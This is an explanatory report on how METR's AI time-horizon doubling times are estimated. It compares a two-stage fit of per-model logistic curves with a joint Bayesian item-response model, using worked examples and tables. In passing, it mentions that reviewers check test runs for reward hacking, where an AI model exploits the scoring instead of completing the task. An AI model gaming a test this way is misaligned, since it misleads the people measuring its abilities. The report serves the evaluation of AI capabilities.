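# Two-stage and joint estimation of the growth in AI time horizons

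## What is a time horizon trend, and what data is it estimated from?

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A time horizon trend is the growth in time horizons across successive AI models, usually given as a doubling time. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The paper found a doubling time of about seven months, using 13 AI models released since 2019.

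METR estimates time horizons by fitting a statistical model to a large table of passes and failures, which lists a time in minutes for each task. The trend comes from either a second fit or the same one, and this choice can affect the answer.

### How tasks become passes and failures

METR's tasks are self-contained pieces of computer work that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The first suite, TH1, draws on three collections. HCAST has 97 tasks that take people between a minute and about 30 hours, RE-Bench has 7 machine learning research problems of eight hours each, and SWAA (software atomic actions) has 66 single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds. A person needs about 3 seconds to pick out the shell script from four file names, 56 minutes to write a script that converts data from one format to another, and eight hours to write custom graphics-card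 code that speeds up a program for testing financial trades.

To find a task's human time, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt it in the same environment as the AI models, with bonuses for success and for speed. The human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is the nth root of the product of the n times. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs 120, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. The calculation excludes failed attempts, and only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded.

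Some human times were set in other ways. METR staff timed the SWAA tasks, three or four times each, with a purpose-built web page. People working on RE-Bench try to get the best score they can in a fixed period, so METR sets the human time at eight hours. For 21 HCAST tasks without a usable human success, researchers estimated the time. METR's fit treats all these times as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) set out to relax that simplification.

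A two-hour time horizon refers to two hours of work by a skilled person who is new to the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts its current estimates, compares the people it times to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Familiarity with the project can make a large difference. On a handful of real issues in METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. The horizon does not measure the AI model's own running time, which is typically several times shorter on tasks the model completes.

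The AI models then attempt the same tasks. Each works inside a scaffold, a program that gives it the task, lets it run commands and returns their output. Kwa and colleagues ran each AI model about eight times on each task, and METR now launches six runs per task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where an AI model exploits the scoring instead of completing the task.

METR scores every run as a pass or a failure, and many tasks have only those two outcomes. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets a threshold to represent human performance. On HCAST, this is the target score that human participants also had to reach. On RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Any score below the threshold counts as a failure, however close it is, which lowers AI models' success rates most on the hardest tasks.

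Repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome. According to METR, GPT-5 passed every run on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a more general figure, that all runs had the same outcome in 83% of pairs of AI model and task, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Six or eight runs of one task therefore provide much less information than the same number of runs on different tasks, and a statistical model that treats every run as independent will give estimates that look more certain than they should.

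### Log scales, doubling times and the line through the points

The tasks in TH1 take humans from one second to about 30 hours, a range of roughly 100,000 to 1. Nearly all of them would be bunched near zero on an ordinary axis. A log scale gives equal space to equal ratios, so the step from 1 minute to 2 is as wide as the step from 4 hours to 8. With base-2 logarithms, each unit is one doubling, so 4 minutes is at 2, 8 minutes is at 3, and 256 minutes is at 8.

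Suppose six invented AI models, A to F, are released six months apart and have estimated horizons of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 256 minutes. On a log base 2 scale, these horizons are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8. A to E lie on a straight line that rises by one every six months, which means a doubling time of six months. F's horizon of 256 minutes is one doubling above the 128 minutes that the line gives for its release date.

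The usual way to fit a single line to all six points is least squares, which picks the straight line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. For A to F, this line climbs 1.14 units every six months, so the doubling time is 6 ÷ 1.14, or 5.25 months. Shifting the last AI model by one doubling has shortened the estimated doubling time by about three weeks.

Whether F deserves that much influence depends on how precisely it was measured. The standard error describes this precision as the typical distance an estimate would move if one repeated the measurement on fresh data. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. If F's standard error is one doubling, its interval runs from 64 minutes to 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours. That range easily includes 128 minutes, the value that would put F back in line with the others.

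Real intervals can be this wide. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left too few failures to establish an upper limit.

### Where each horizon comes from

METR estimates each time horizon by fitting a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, to an AI model's passes and failures. When plotted against human time on a log scale, the model's success rate usually starts high on tasks of a few seconds, falls as tasks get longer and flattens out near zero. The time horizon is the human time at which the fitted curve crosses 50%, and horizons for other success rates can be read off the same way. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kwa and colleagues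 obtained a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

This approach borrows from item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring tests. The theory assigns an ability to every test-taker and a difficulty to every question, and lets the chance of a correct answer depend only on the gap between them. With $\theta_j$ for the ability of AI model $j$ and $b_i$ for the difficulty of task $i$:

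$$\Pr(\text{AI model } j \text{ passes task } i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}}$$

An AI model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing it. The chance is 73% if the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 12% if it is two units below. Abilities and difficulties are both unobserved, so researchers infer them from which models pass which tasks. For example, a task that only the strongest models pass must have a high difficulty.

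Kwa and colleagues kept the curve but replaced the unobserved difficulty with the logarithm of human time, $t_i$. An AI model's ability is then measured directly in minutes, as its horizon $h_j$. The substitution is well supported on average, since the correlation between a task's log human time and the AI models' average success on it is −0.91.

Task length predicts difficulty less well for individual tasks. Two one-hour tasks can differ greatly in how difficult they are for AI models, perhaps because one requires knowledge that the models already have and people must look up. Kwa and colleagues compared each AI model's success on each task with the success predicted from the task's length. The differences had an average correlation of 0.40 between models, which means that the same tasks tend to be unexpectedly easy or hard for many models at once.

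A task effect is the difference between a task's actual difficulty and the difficulty predicted from its human time. Modelling it as a random effect means treating all the task effects as draws from one common distribution, centred on zero, and estimating that distribution's standard deviation, $\sigma$, from all the tasks together. If each effect were estimated separately, each estimate would be based on little data. The larger $\sigma$ is, the more tasks with the same human time tend to differ in difficulty, and the less accurately human time predicts difficulty.

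### The public data: TH1 and TH1.1

METR publishes its run-level results and analysis code, so outsiders can refit the data with other statistical models. METR has made two releases, the TH1 suite in March 2025 and the enlarged TH1.1 suite in January 2026. The figures below come from METR's announcement of TH1.1.

| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
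| Of these, with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| AI models with an estimated horizon, January 2026 | 33 | 14 |

The tasks are grouped into families of similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes. In TH1, the 97 HCAST tasks form 46 families and the 66 SWAA tasks form 5. An AI model that can do one task in a family can often do the others, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the family's size. A family of nine tasks therefore counts as three tasks.

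For TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15, and changed the definition or the human time of another 53. It also moved its testing to different software, which had a relatively small effect on the results. Changing the tasks had a larger effect. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a GPT-4 version from November 2023 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Most of the new values lie within the old confidence intervals, but a horizon still depends on the set of tasks as well as the AI model.

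METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so any trend that reaches back to 2019 combines old estimates with new ones. METR kept adding AI models during 2026, and Nguyen and Fithian had data from 26 AI models on the 228 tasks for *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). The January values for recent AI models are somewhat too high because of a mistake in the regularization, a penalty that restrains the fitted curve. Correcting it lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

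The data is weakest for long tasks. TH1.1 has 31 of them, more than twice as many as TH1, but METR measured human times for only 5 and the other 26 rely on estimates. Cost is a large part of the reason. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take over 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The newest AI models have horizons in the range of these long tasks, so the data points that are most informative about recent growth depend on the least certain human times.

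On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its TH1.1 estimates and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable on that suite. On 20 November, it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks with far longer estimated human times and tasks that are more open-ended. Longer tasks should help to set upper limits on the time horizons of the strongest AI models, although estimated human times have the same weakness as before. The reanalyses by Zhao and by Nguyen and Fithian use the older data.

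### Two ways to estimate the trend

The two-stage procedure first fits a logistic curve to each AI model's passes and failures and reads the model's horizon, $h_j$, from the curve. It then regresses the log horizons on release date, $d_j$, by least squares and converts the slope into a doubling time.

A joint model uses the individual runs to estimate the ability of each AI model, the difficulty of each task and the trend in ability over release dates, all at the same time. It assumes that abilities scatter around the trend line with a standard deviation $\tau$, so the estimates of the abilities and the line depend on each other.

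The two procedures differ in how they handle measurement error. The second stage of the two-stage procedure ignores the uncertainty in F's 256-minute estimate unless the analyst also supplies its standard error, whereas a joint model is fitted directly to the underlying runs. As a result, the two procedures can give a poorly measured AI model like F different horizons and different amounts of influence on the trend line. The remaining question is whether these differences change the estimated doubling time or only the width of the interval around it.

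## How does the two-stage procedure get from test runs to a doubling time?

Stage one of the two-stage procedure estimates a time horizon for each AI model separately, using its passes and failures on the test runs. Each AI model typically has eight runs on each of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, or about 1,800 runs in total. Stage two fits the trend to the horizons of several AI models.

### Stage one: a curve for each AI model

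Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, an updated version of METR's original paper, write the chance that AI model $j$ passes task $i$ as

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_j(\log h_j - \log t_i)}}$$

Here $t_i$ is the task's human time, $h_j$ is the AI model's horizon, and $\beta_j$ is the steepness of its curve. The logarithms are natural. When $t_i$ equals $h_j$, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%, whatever the steepness.

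The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing:

$$\frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}} = \left(\frac{h_j}{t_i}\right)^{\beta_j}$$

Suppose an AI model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a steepness of 1. On a 15-minute task, its odds of passing are 60 ÷ 15, or 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance. On a four-hour task, the odds are 1 to 4, or 20%. With a steepness of 2, the chances would be 94% and 6%.

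The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and solving for the human time that gives those odds yields

$$h_j^{80\%} = h_j \left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta_j}$$

At a steepness of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and at a steepness of 0.5 it is a sixteenth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes and 80% horizon of 15 minutes imply a steepness of about 1. For any other success rate $p$, METR replaces the 1/4 with $1/p - 1$. This would give Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 95% horizon of about 3 minutes, but Kwa and colleagues do not trust horizons at such high success rates, because measuring them well would take a very large set of tasks with almost no scoring errors.

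To fit the curve, METR searches for the $h_j$ and $\beta_j$ that make the AI model's actual results most probable. More exactly, it maximises the weighted log-likelihood

$$\sum_i w_i \left[ s_{ij} \log p_{ij} + (1 - s_{ij}) \log (1 - p_{ij}) \right], \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the share of runs that the AI model passed and $n_i$ is the number of tasks in the task's family. Families in TH1.1 have between 1 and 20 tasks, so the weights range from 1 down to 0.22.

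The logarithms heavily penalise predictions that are confident but wrong. If the curve predicts a 90% chance of success and the AI model fails every run, the task contributes −2.3 to the sum before weighting. If the prediction is 99.9%, it contributes −6.9. A few surprising failures on very short tasks can therefore flatten the whole curve, including the part that determines the horizon.

METR demonstrated this effect on Claude Opus 4.6 by changing all its results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. This improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. Without the failures on short tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50% earlier. An AI model's horizon thus depends partly on tasks hundreds of times shorter than the horizon itself.

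Kwa and colleagues say the logistic curve fits the results fairly well, with a jump in success rates at about one minute, where the SWAA tasks end and the HCAST tasks begin.

### How stage one differs from standard item response theory

In an appendix, Kwa and colleagues compare their curve with the two-parameter logistic model, a standard form of item response theory. That statistical model gives every task a difficulty $b_i$ and a steepness of its own, here written $a_i$:

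$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_j - b_i)}}$$

The usual approach estimates the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses from the test results. METR replaces each difficulty with $\log t_i$, so that $\theta_j$ becomes $\log h_j$, and gives each AI model, rather than each task, its own steepness.

For 14 AI models and 228 tasks, these changes reduce the number of parameters from 470 to 28. The standard approach has an ability for each AI model and a difficulty and a steepness for each task, while METR's curves have two parameters per AI model. The changes also mean that METR doesn't have to convert abstract ability scores into minutes.

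In exchange, METR assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the log of human time and that two tasks with the same human time are equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian relax the straight-line assumption by fitting flexible curves called splines. Kwa and colleagues mention another drawback, which is that METR loses tools that test designers use to see which questions are most informative about ability. Such tools could help build a suite that measures AI models well with fewer tasks.

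An earlier version of the appendix starts from a statistical model with a third parameter, the chance of guessing the answer correctly. Kwa and colleagues set this chance to zero, although some SWAA questions offer four choices, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time. They found this simplification affected only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a blog post that proposes a joint model, calls the two stages "good modeling" with some non-standard choices, including how they treat the slope. Most of those choices follow from wanting each AI model's horizon to depend only on that model's runs and a list of human times.

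### Stage two: a line through the horizons

Stage two fits the equation

$$\log h_j = a + g\,d_j + e_j$$

where $d_j$ is the release date in years, $a$ sets the height of the line, $g$ is its slope, and $e_j$ is the distance of AI model $j$ from the line. METR estimates $a$ and $g$ by ordinary least squares. METR includes only AI models that were at or near the frontier when they came out. The release date is the day on which the developer first announced the AI model. For GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, whose original versions are no longer available, Kwa and colleagues tested the closest substitutes and kept the original dates.

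Over a period of $T$ years, the line rises by $gT$. The horizon doubles when its logarithm has risen by $\log 2$, so

$$\text{doubling time} = \frac{\log 2}{g}$$

With base-2 logarithms, $\log 2$ is 1 and the doubling time is simply one divided by the slope.

The table replaces the invented models A to F with six real AI models. Their horizons are the TH1.1 values that METR published in January 2026, before a March 2026 correction lowered recent horizons. The last column gives the value of the least-squares line on each release date.

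| AI model | Release date | Days after GPT-4 | Horizon (minutes) | Log base 2 of horizon | Line (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.81 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 713 | 60 | 5.91 | 83 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 764 | 121 | 6.92 | 105 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 800 | 101 | 6.66 | 123 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 877 | 214 | 7.74 | 175 |
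| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 986 | 320 | 8.32 | 287 |

The slope is calculated from each AI model's distance from the average release date, which is 690 days after GPT-4, and its distance from the average log horizon, which is 6.23. Multiplying the two distances for each model and adding up the products gives 4,044. The squared distances from the average date add up to 616,790. Dividing the first sum by the second gives a slope of 0.00656 doublings per day, or 2.4 per year. The doubling time is one divided by the slope, about 152 days, or five months.

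Without GPT-4, the same calculation gives a doubling time of about 118 days. GPT-4 came out 690 days before the average release date, while the next most distant AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, came out 296 days after it. The fitted line therefore passes close to GPT-4, and its slope depends mostly on the gap between GPT-4 and the five AI models of 2025. The horizons of those five rise more steeply on their own, and a line through them, extended back to March 2023, would give GPT-4 a horizon of about one minute instead of 3.5 minutes.

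The example illustrates the method and is not METR's own trend. METR's January fit for AI models released since 2023 included more models than the example and gave a doubling time of 131 days.

### What can and cannot change the slope

A mistake that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. If all six horizons were twice as long, each base-2 logarithm would be one higher, and the line would move up without changing slope. Such errors also affect long forecasts much less than errors in the slope do. Kwa and colleagues give the example of o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes, which is about eight doublings short of a working month. At 218 days per doubling, they would take 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon adds 0.6 years to the forecast, while a doubling time twice as long adds 4.8 years.

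The same reasoning explains why trends at different success rates tend to have similar slopes. If every AI model's curve had the same steepness, each model's 80% horizon would be the same fraction of its 50% horizon, and both trends would have the same slope. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 204 days for 80% horizons and 207 days for 50% horizons. But the 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter, which corresponds to a steepness between about 0.8 and 1.

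The straight line is one of several trends that Kwa and colleagues considered. They also tried a trend that is straight on an ordinary scale and a hyperbolic one that rises towards infinity at a fixed date, but both fitted poorly. With only a dozen AI models, they expected curves with more parameters to overfit, meaning to follow chance variation in the data and predict badly.

Ordinary least squares also gives every horizon equal weight, however precisely METR measured it. Weighted least squares gives more weight to horizons measured more precisely, usually in proportion to one divided by the squared standard error. According to Kwa and colleagues, the trend is not sensitive to this choice, although none of the eight robustness checks in their appendix compares the two methods in isolation.

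For the six AI models above, taking the weights from METR's January confidence intervals changes the doubling time by less than a day. The standard errors implied by those intervals range only from 0.37 to 0.54 doublings, so the most certain horizon gets about twice the weight of the least certain one. Weights would matter more if one horizon were far less certain than the rest and lay far from the line.

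### The practical case for two stages

The log-likelihood splits into a separate sum for each AI model, so anyone can check an AI model's horizon using only that AI model's results and trace a surprising value to particular tasks. For example, METR found that excluding tasks with public content cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other AI models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%.

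Nearly all of the difference from Claude Opus 4.5 came from RE-Bench. The success rate rose from 0 to 100% on one of its tasks and from 25 to 100% on another. Anthropic, which developed both models, told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect one horizon. Because each AI model has its own curve, METR could investigate this result without making assumptions about the other models.

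Adding a new AI model also doesn't change the old horizons. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.5, the other five AI models in the table gave a doubling time of 155 days. Adding it changed the doubling time to about 152 days but left the five horizons the same. In standard item response theory, a new AI model's passes and failures change the estimated difficulty of the tasks, which changes the estimated ability of every other AI model. Stable old values are very convenient for an organisation that publishes its estimates and updates them every few months. METR's old values do change when it changes the tasks, as they did between TH1 and TH1.1.

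Stage one does not use release dates, so they do not affect the horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, for example, is 60 minutes, even though the trend line gives 83 minutes for its release date. Because the horizons do not depend on any assumption about the shape of the trend, a reader can use them to test whether progress has been steady, sped up or stalled.

This separation also makes the results easy to reuse. Epoch AI, a research organisation, takes the figures on its *METR Time Horizons* page directly from METR. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding agents, reruns only stage two, which requires just a short table of horizons and dates. It fits new lines to METR's 50% and 80% horizons, leaving out AI models with 50% horizons above 16 hours, and extends those lines to tasks of a working day, week, month and year.

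### The information lost between stages

*The Customer Is the Builder* gets a range for its projections by resampling the AI models in its short table of horizons 10,000 times. The resulting bands show how much the trend depends on which AI models are in the table, but they exclude the uncertainty that comes from METR's limited sample of tasks, because a table of horizons alone doesn't include it.

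Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis loses some information in each of three steps, and write that "end-to-end methods could be more data-efficient". An end-to-end method would estimate the trend from the original human times and test runs in a single fit.

METR converts the human attempts at each task into one time, calculates a horizon for each AI model, and regresses the horizons on release date. The first step treats a time from one person the same as an average from five people who agreed closely. The second reduces about 1,800 runs per model to one number and discards which tasks the model passed. The regression then treats GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes and o3's of 121 minutes as equally reliable, although GPT-4's confidence interval is wider on a log scale.

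Kwa and colleagues leave open how much a single fit would help. A year later, METR reviewed modelling assumptions and listed Bayesian models, and models in which a task's difficulty is not fixed by how long it takes humans, among the options it had not yet explored thoroughly. It thought these were relatively unlikely to move the horizons outside the existing confidence intervals, which often run from half the estimate to twice the estimate.

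## What does a single joint model of all AI models and tasks look like?

A joint model has three linked equations. One gives the chance that an AI model passes a task, another predicts each task's difficulty from its human time, and the third predicts each AI model's ability from its release date. Jonas Moss fitted a joint model to the TH1.1 data in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), and the equations below follow that model's structure.

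### From ability and difficulty to a pass

The bottom layer is the two-parameter logistic model, which in log odds is

$$\log \frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}} = a_i(\theta_j - b_i)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is again the AI model's ability and $b_i$ is the task's difficulty. The task's steepness, $a_i$, is usually called its discrimination. All logarithms in these equations are natural.

Suppose ability and difficulty are both measured in log minutes. GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes is then an ability of 5.37, and an average one-hour task has a difficulty of 4.09. The gap is 1.28, which gives GPT-5 a 78% chance of passing if the task's discrimination is 1. The chance would be 93% with a discrimination of 2 and 65% with 0.5. Tasks with low discrimination provide little information about ability, because weak AI models sometimes pass them and strong ones sometimes fail.

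METR's curves instead give each AI model its own steepness, so which of two AI models does better can depend on the length of the task. For example, one AI model might have a horizon of 60 minutes and a steepness of 0.5, and another a horizon of 50 minutes and a steepness of 2. On a 10-minute task, the first has a 71% chance of success and the second has a 96% chance. On a four-hour task, their chances are 33% and 4%. When steepness belongs to the task, the AI model with the higher ability has the better chance on every task, so a single number is enough to rank them.

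There is some evidence against giving each AI model its own steepness. In its March 2026 note, METR repeatedly left out one task family, refitted an AI model's curve and predicted the missing results. The shared-slope fit, which uses one steepness for all AI models, predicted them better than any other curve METR tried. METR did not test a separate discrimination for each task, so this result does not show whether Moss's choice is better still.

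### From human time to difficulty

The next layer connects difficulty to human time:

$$b_i = \kappa + \gamma \log t_i + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

Human time $t_i$ is in minutes, so $\kappa$ is the difficulty of an average one-minute task, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The difficulty slope, $\gamma$, is how much difficulty increases per unit of log human time. The notation on the right means that the task effects, $u_i$, follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$.

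This layer lets us express abilities in minutes. It also helps with tasks whose test results contain little information. If every AI model fails a task, the difficulty that best fits the results is infinite. The time humans need for the task gives a more sensible starting estimate, so a ten-hour task that no model passes is rated somewhat harder than a typical ten-hour task.

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) had to deal with this problem differently in *BRIDGE*. Their method predicts human times from AI models' results and uses known human times only after estimating the difficulties. For a set of cybersecurity challenges, they excluded every task that no AI model had solved, because the difficulty estimates would have been unreliable.

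### From release date to ability

The top layer contains the trend:

$$\theta_j = \alpha + \delta d_j + v_j, \qquad v_j \sim N(0, \tau^2)$$

Here $d_j$ is the release date in years, $\alpha$ sets the height of the line, and $\delta$ is the growth in ability per year. The last term, $v_j$, is the AI model's distance from the line, and $\tau$ is the scatter around the line.

For the six AI models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the least-squares line rises by 2.4 doublings a year, or 1.66 in log minutes. GPT-5 is about 0.2 above that line and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 0.3 below it.

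The scatter term allows two AI models released on the same day to differ in ability. Without it, the thousands of test runs would all count as direct evidence about the trend, and the interval around the doubling time would be far too narrow. With it, even a million runs on GPT-5 would establish only GPT-5's ability, not whether GPT-5 was typical of AI models released in August 2025.

### How the layers work together

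Let $y_{ij}$ be the number of runs of task $i$ that AI model $j$ passed, out of $n_{ij}$. For any proposed set of abilities, difficulties and trend values, the joint model calculates

$$\prod_{i,j} p_{ij}^{\,y_{ij}} (1-p_{ij})^{n_{ij}-y_{ij}} \;\times\; \prod_i N(b_i;\, \kappa + \gamma \log t_i,\, \sigma^2) \;\times\; \prod_j N(\theta_j;\, \alpha + \delta d_j,\, \tau^2)$$

where $N(x; m, s^2)$ is the height at $x$ of a normal curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The product is large when the abilities and difficulties match the test results, the difficulties are close to what human time predicts, and the abilities are close to the trend. A value that improves one part can make another worse, and the fit finds the best compromises.

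The joint model adds only six parameters to standard item response theory: $\kappa$, $\gamma$, $\sigma$, $\alpha$, $\delta$ and $\tau$. These parameters constrain the task difficulties and model abilities, which makes both easier to estimate.

### Why the scale must be fixed

Ability and difficulty have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty does not change the gaps between them, so the predicted chances of success stay the same. They also have no natural unit. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination also leaves the predictions unchanged. All these sets of numbers fit the test results equally well, so the analyst has to choose a zero and a unit.

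There are several ways to do this. Liu and colleagues centre abilities and difficulties at zero. Nguyen and Fithian set average difficulty equal to log human time at the shortest and longest human times in the data. One can also set $\kappa$ to 0 and $\gamma$ to 1, which puts abilities in log minutes, as in the GPT-5 example.

The choice does not affect horizons or doubling times. For a task with a task effect of zero, and whatever its discrimination, the chance of success is 50% at the human time $h_j$ that satisfies

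$$\theta_j = \kappa + \gamma \log h_j$$

Rearranging gives the log horizon:

$$\log h_j = \frac{\theta_j - \kappa}{\gamma}$$

Substituting the trend line for $\theta_j$, without the scatter, gives

$$\log h(d) = \frac{\alpha - \kappa}{\gamma} + \frac{\delta}{\gamma}\, d$$

The log horizon therefore rises by $\delta/\gamma$ per year. One doubling is a rise of $\ln 2$, so

$$\text{doubling time} = \frac{\gamma \ln 2}{\delta}$$

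With $\gamma$ at 1 and $\delta$ at 1.66, the doubling time is 0.42 years, or five months. Doubling the scale would change $\gamma$ to 2 and $\delta$ to 3.32 but leave the doubling time the same.

Once the scale is fixed, errors in the difficulty slope $\gamma$ affect the doubling time. If the estimate of $\gamma$ is 10% too high and the estimated growth in ability is right, the doubling time will be 10% too long. METR's procedure avoids this source of error by setting difficulty equal to log human time.

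The equations also show how the shared-slope fit relates to the joint model. With no task effects and the same discrimination $a$ for every task, the log odds of success become

$$a\gamma(\log h_j - \log t_i)$$

This is METR's logistic curve with one common steepness, $a\gamma$. The shared-slope fit is the special case in which human time determines difficulty exactly.

### What the priors do

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior for each unknown number, which is its probability distribution before seeing the results. Combining the priors with the data gives the posterior, the distribution given those results. A prior centred on zero can fix the position of the ability scale, and other priors can keep quantities such as $\sigma$ positive and rule out absurd values.

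The normal distributions for task effects and scatter are also priors, but the data help determine their widths. Statisticians call such priors hierarchical. *Item-response theory models*, from the documentation for Stan, the statistical program Moss used, recommends hierarchical priors for real applications. In its simulated exam with 400 students and 100 questions, wider fixed priors still changed the results noticeably.

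A rough calculation suggests that a prior centred on zero growth would change the estimated doubling time substantially only if the prior were narrow. Suppose the data alone put growth at 1.93 log units a year, a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a standard error of 0.16. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 would lengthen the doubling time only to 4.4 months. A standard deviation of 0.25 would lengthen it to 6.1 months, because the observed growth rate would be extremely unlikely under that prior.

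### Moss's Bayesian model

Moss's model has all three layers, with a discrimination for each task, a normally distributed task effect and a random effect for each AI model. Moss measures release dates from their average, September 2024, so $\alpha$ is the typical ability at that time. The version with a straight trend matches the equations above. Moss also tried three other growth shapes, which change only the top layer.

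Moss fitted the model in Stan, which produces many plausible sets of parameter values instead of one best set. Four chains each produced 1,000 sets after a warm-up. Each set contains a value for every ability, difficulty and trend parameter, so it implies its own doubling time. The median doubling time was 4.3 months, and 95% of the values were between 3.7 and 5.1 months. This range accounts for uncertainty about abilities and task difficulties.

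The coding assistants Codex and Claude Code chose the priors. Moss judged them reasonable, gave their details only in the published code and did not test how the results change under different priors. He expected little effect because the dataset is large. That argument is convincing for the difficulty slope, which 228 tasks help to determine, but weaker for the growth rate and the scatter, because the data include at most a couple of dozen AI models, however many runs each one has. The calculation above suggests that an ordinary vague prior would change the estimated doubling time little, and a test with different priors would be an easy way to confirm this.

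The most striking estimate is the spread of task effects. Moss puts $\sigma$ at 1.51, and expresses it in minutes by asking how long an average task would have to be to match a given task's difficulty. This equivalent time, $t_i^*$, satisfies

$$\kappa + \gamma \log t_i^* = \kappa + \gamma \log t_i + u_i$$

which gives

$$t_i^* = t_i\, e^{u_i/\gamma}$$

A task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard as an average task 4.7 times longer, and at two standard deviations the factor is roughly 23. These figures imply a difficulty slope just under 1.

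For a one-hour task, one standard deviation either way covers equivalent times from about 13 minutes to 4 hours 40 minutes. With a discrimination of 1, GPT-5 would have a 94% chance of passing a task at the easy end and a 43% chance at the hard end. About a third of one-hour tasks would fall outside this range. METR's curves give GPT-5 the same predicted chance on every one-hour task.

Some of this spread comes from mistakes in the human times. If a task takes people three hours but is listed at one, it will look unusually hard for AI models. Moss treats the listed times as exact, so $\sigma$ includes the effect of these mistakes. METR's March note puts the typical error in a researcher's estimate of human time at 1.05 log units. Even if every task had an error that large, the errors would account for less than half the variance in task effects, and removing them would reduce the 4.7 to about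 3. Most tasks have measured times with smaller errors, so a large part of the spread probably reflects real differences between what is hard for people and what is hard for AI models.

Moss also checked whether difficulty rises in a straight line with log human time and saw little curvature, apart from a cluster of very short tasks that were easier than expected. Nguyen and Fithian's fit, which allows a curve, is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A straight line therefore summarizes the whole range reasonably well but may be wrong for part of it.

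The layered structure makes it fairly easy to add an equation for errors in human times. Korenblit, a data science undergraduate who replied to Moss's post, added one using METR's records of individual human attempts. Moss had suggested the Weibull distribution, which engineers often use for the time until a component fails. Korenblit found that it fitted worse than a log-normal distribution, and that a Student-t distribution, which allows more extreme values, fitted best. A few people take far longer than others on the same task, but the logarithm of a Weibull variable is always skewed toward short times. These results come from a forum comment rather than a reviewed study, but Korenblit published the code.

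### Shared difficulties and a trend inside the fit

"Joint" can refer to estimating each task's difficulty from the results of all AI models, or to estimating the trend in the same fit as the models' abilities. Liu and colleagues write that they "jointly estimate latent task difficulty and model capability", but they calculate the trend afterwards, so their model is not joint in this report's sense.

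| Design | Steepness | Task difficulty | Trend over release dates |
|---|---|---|---|
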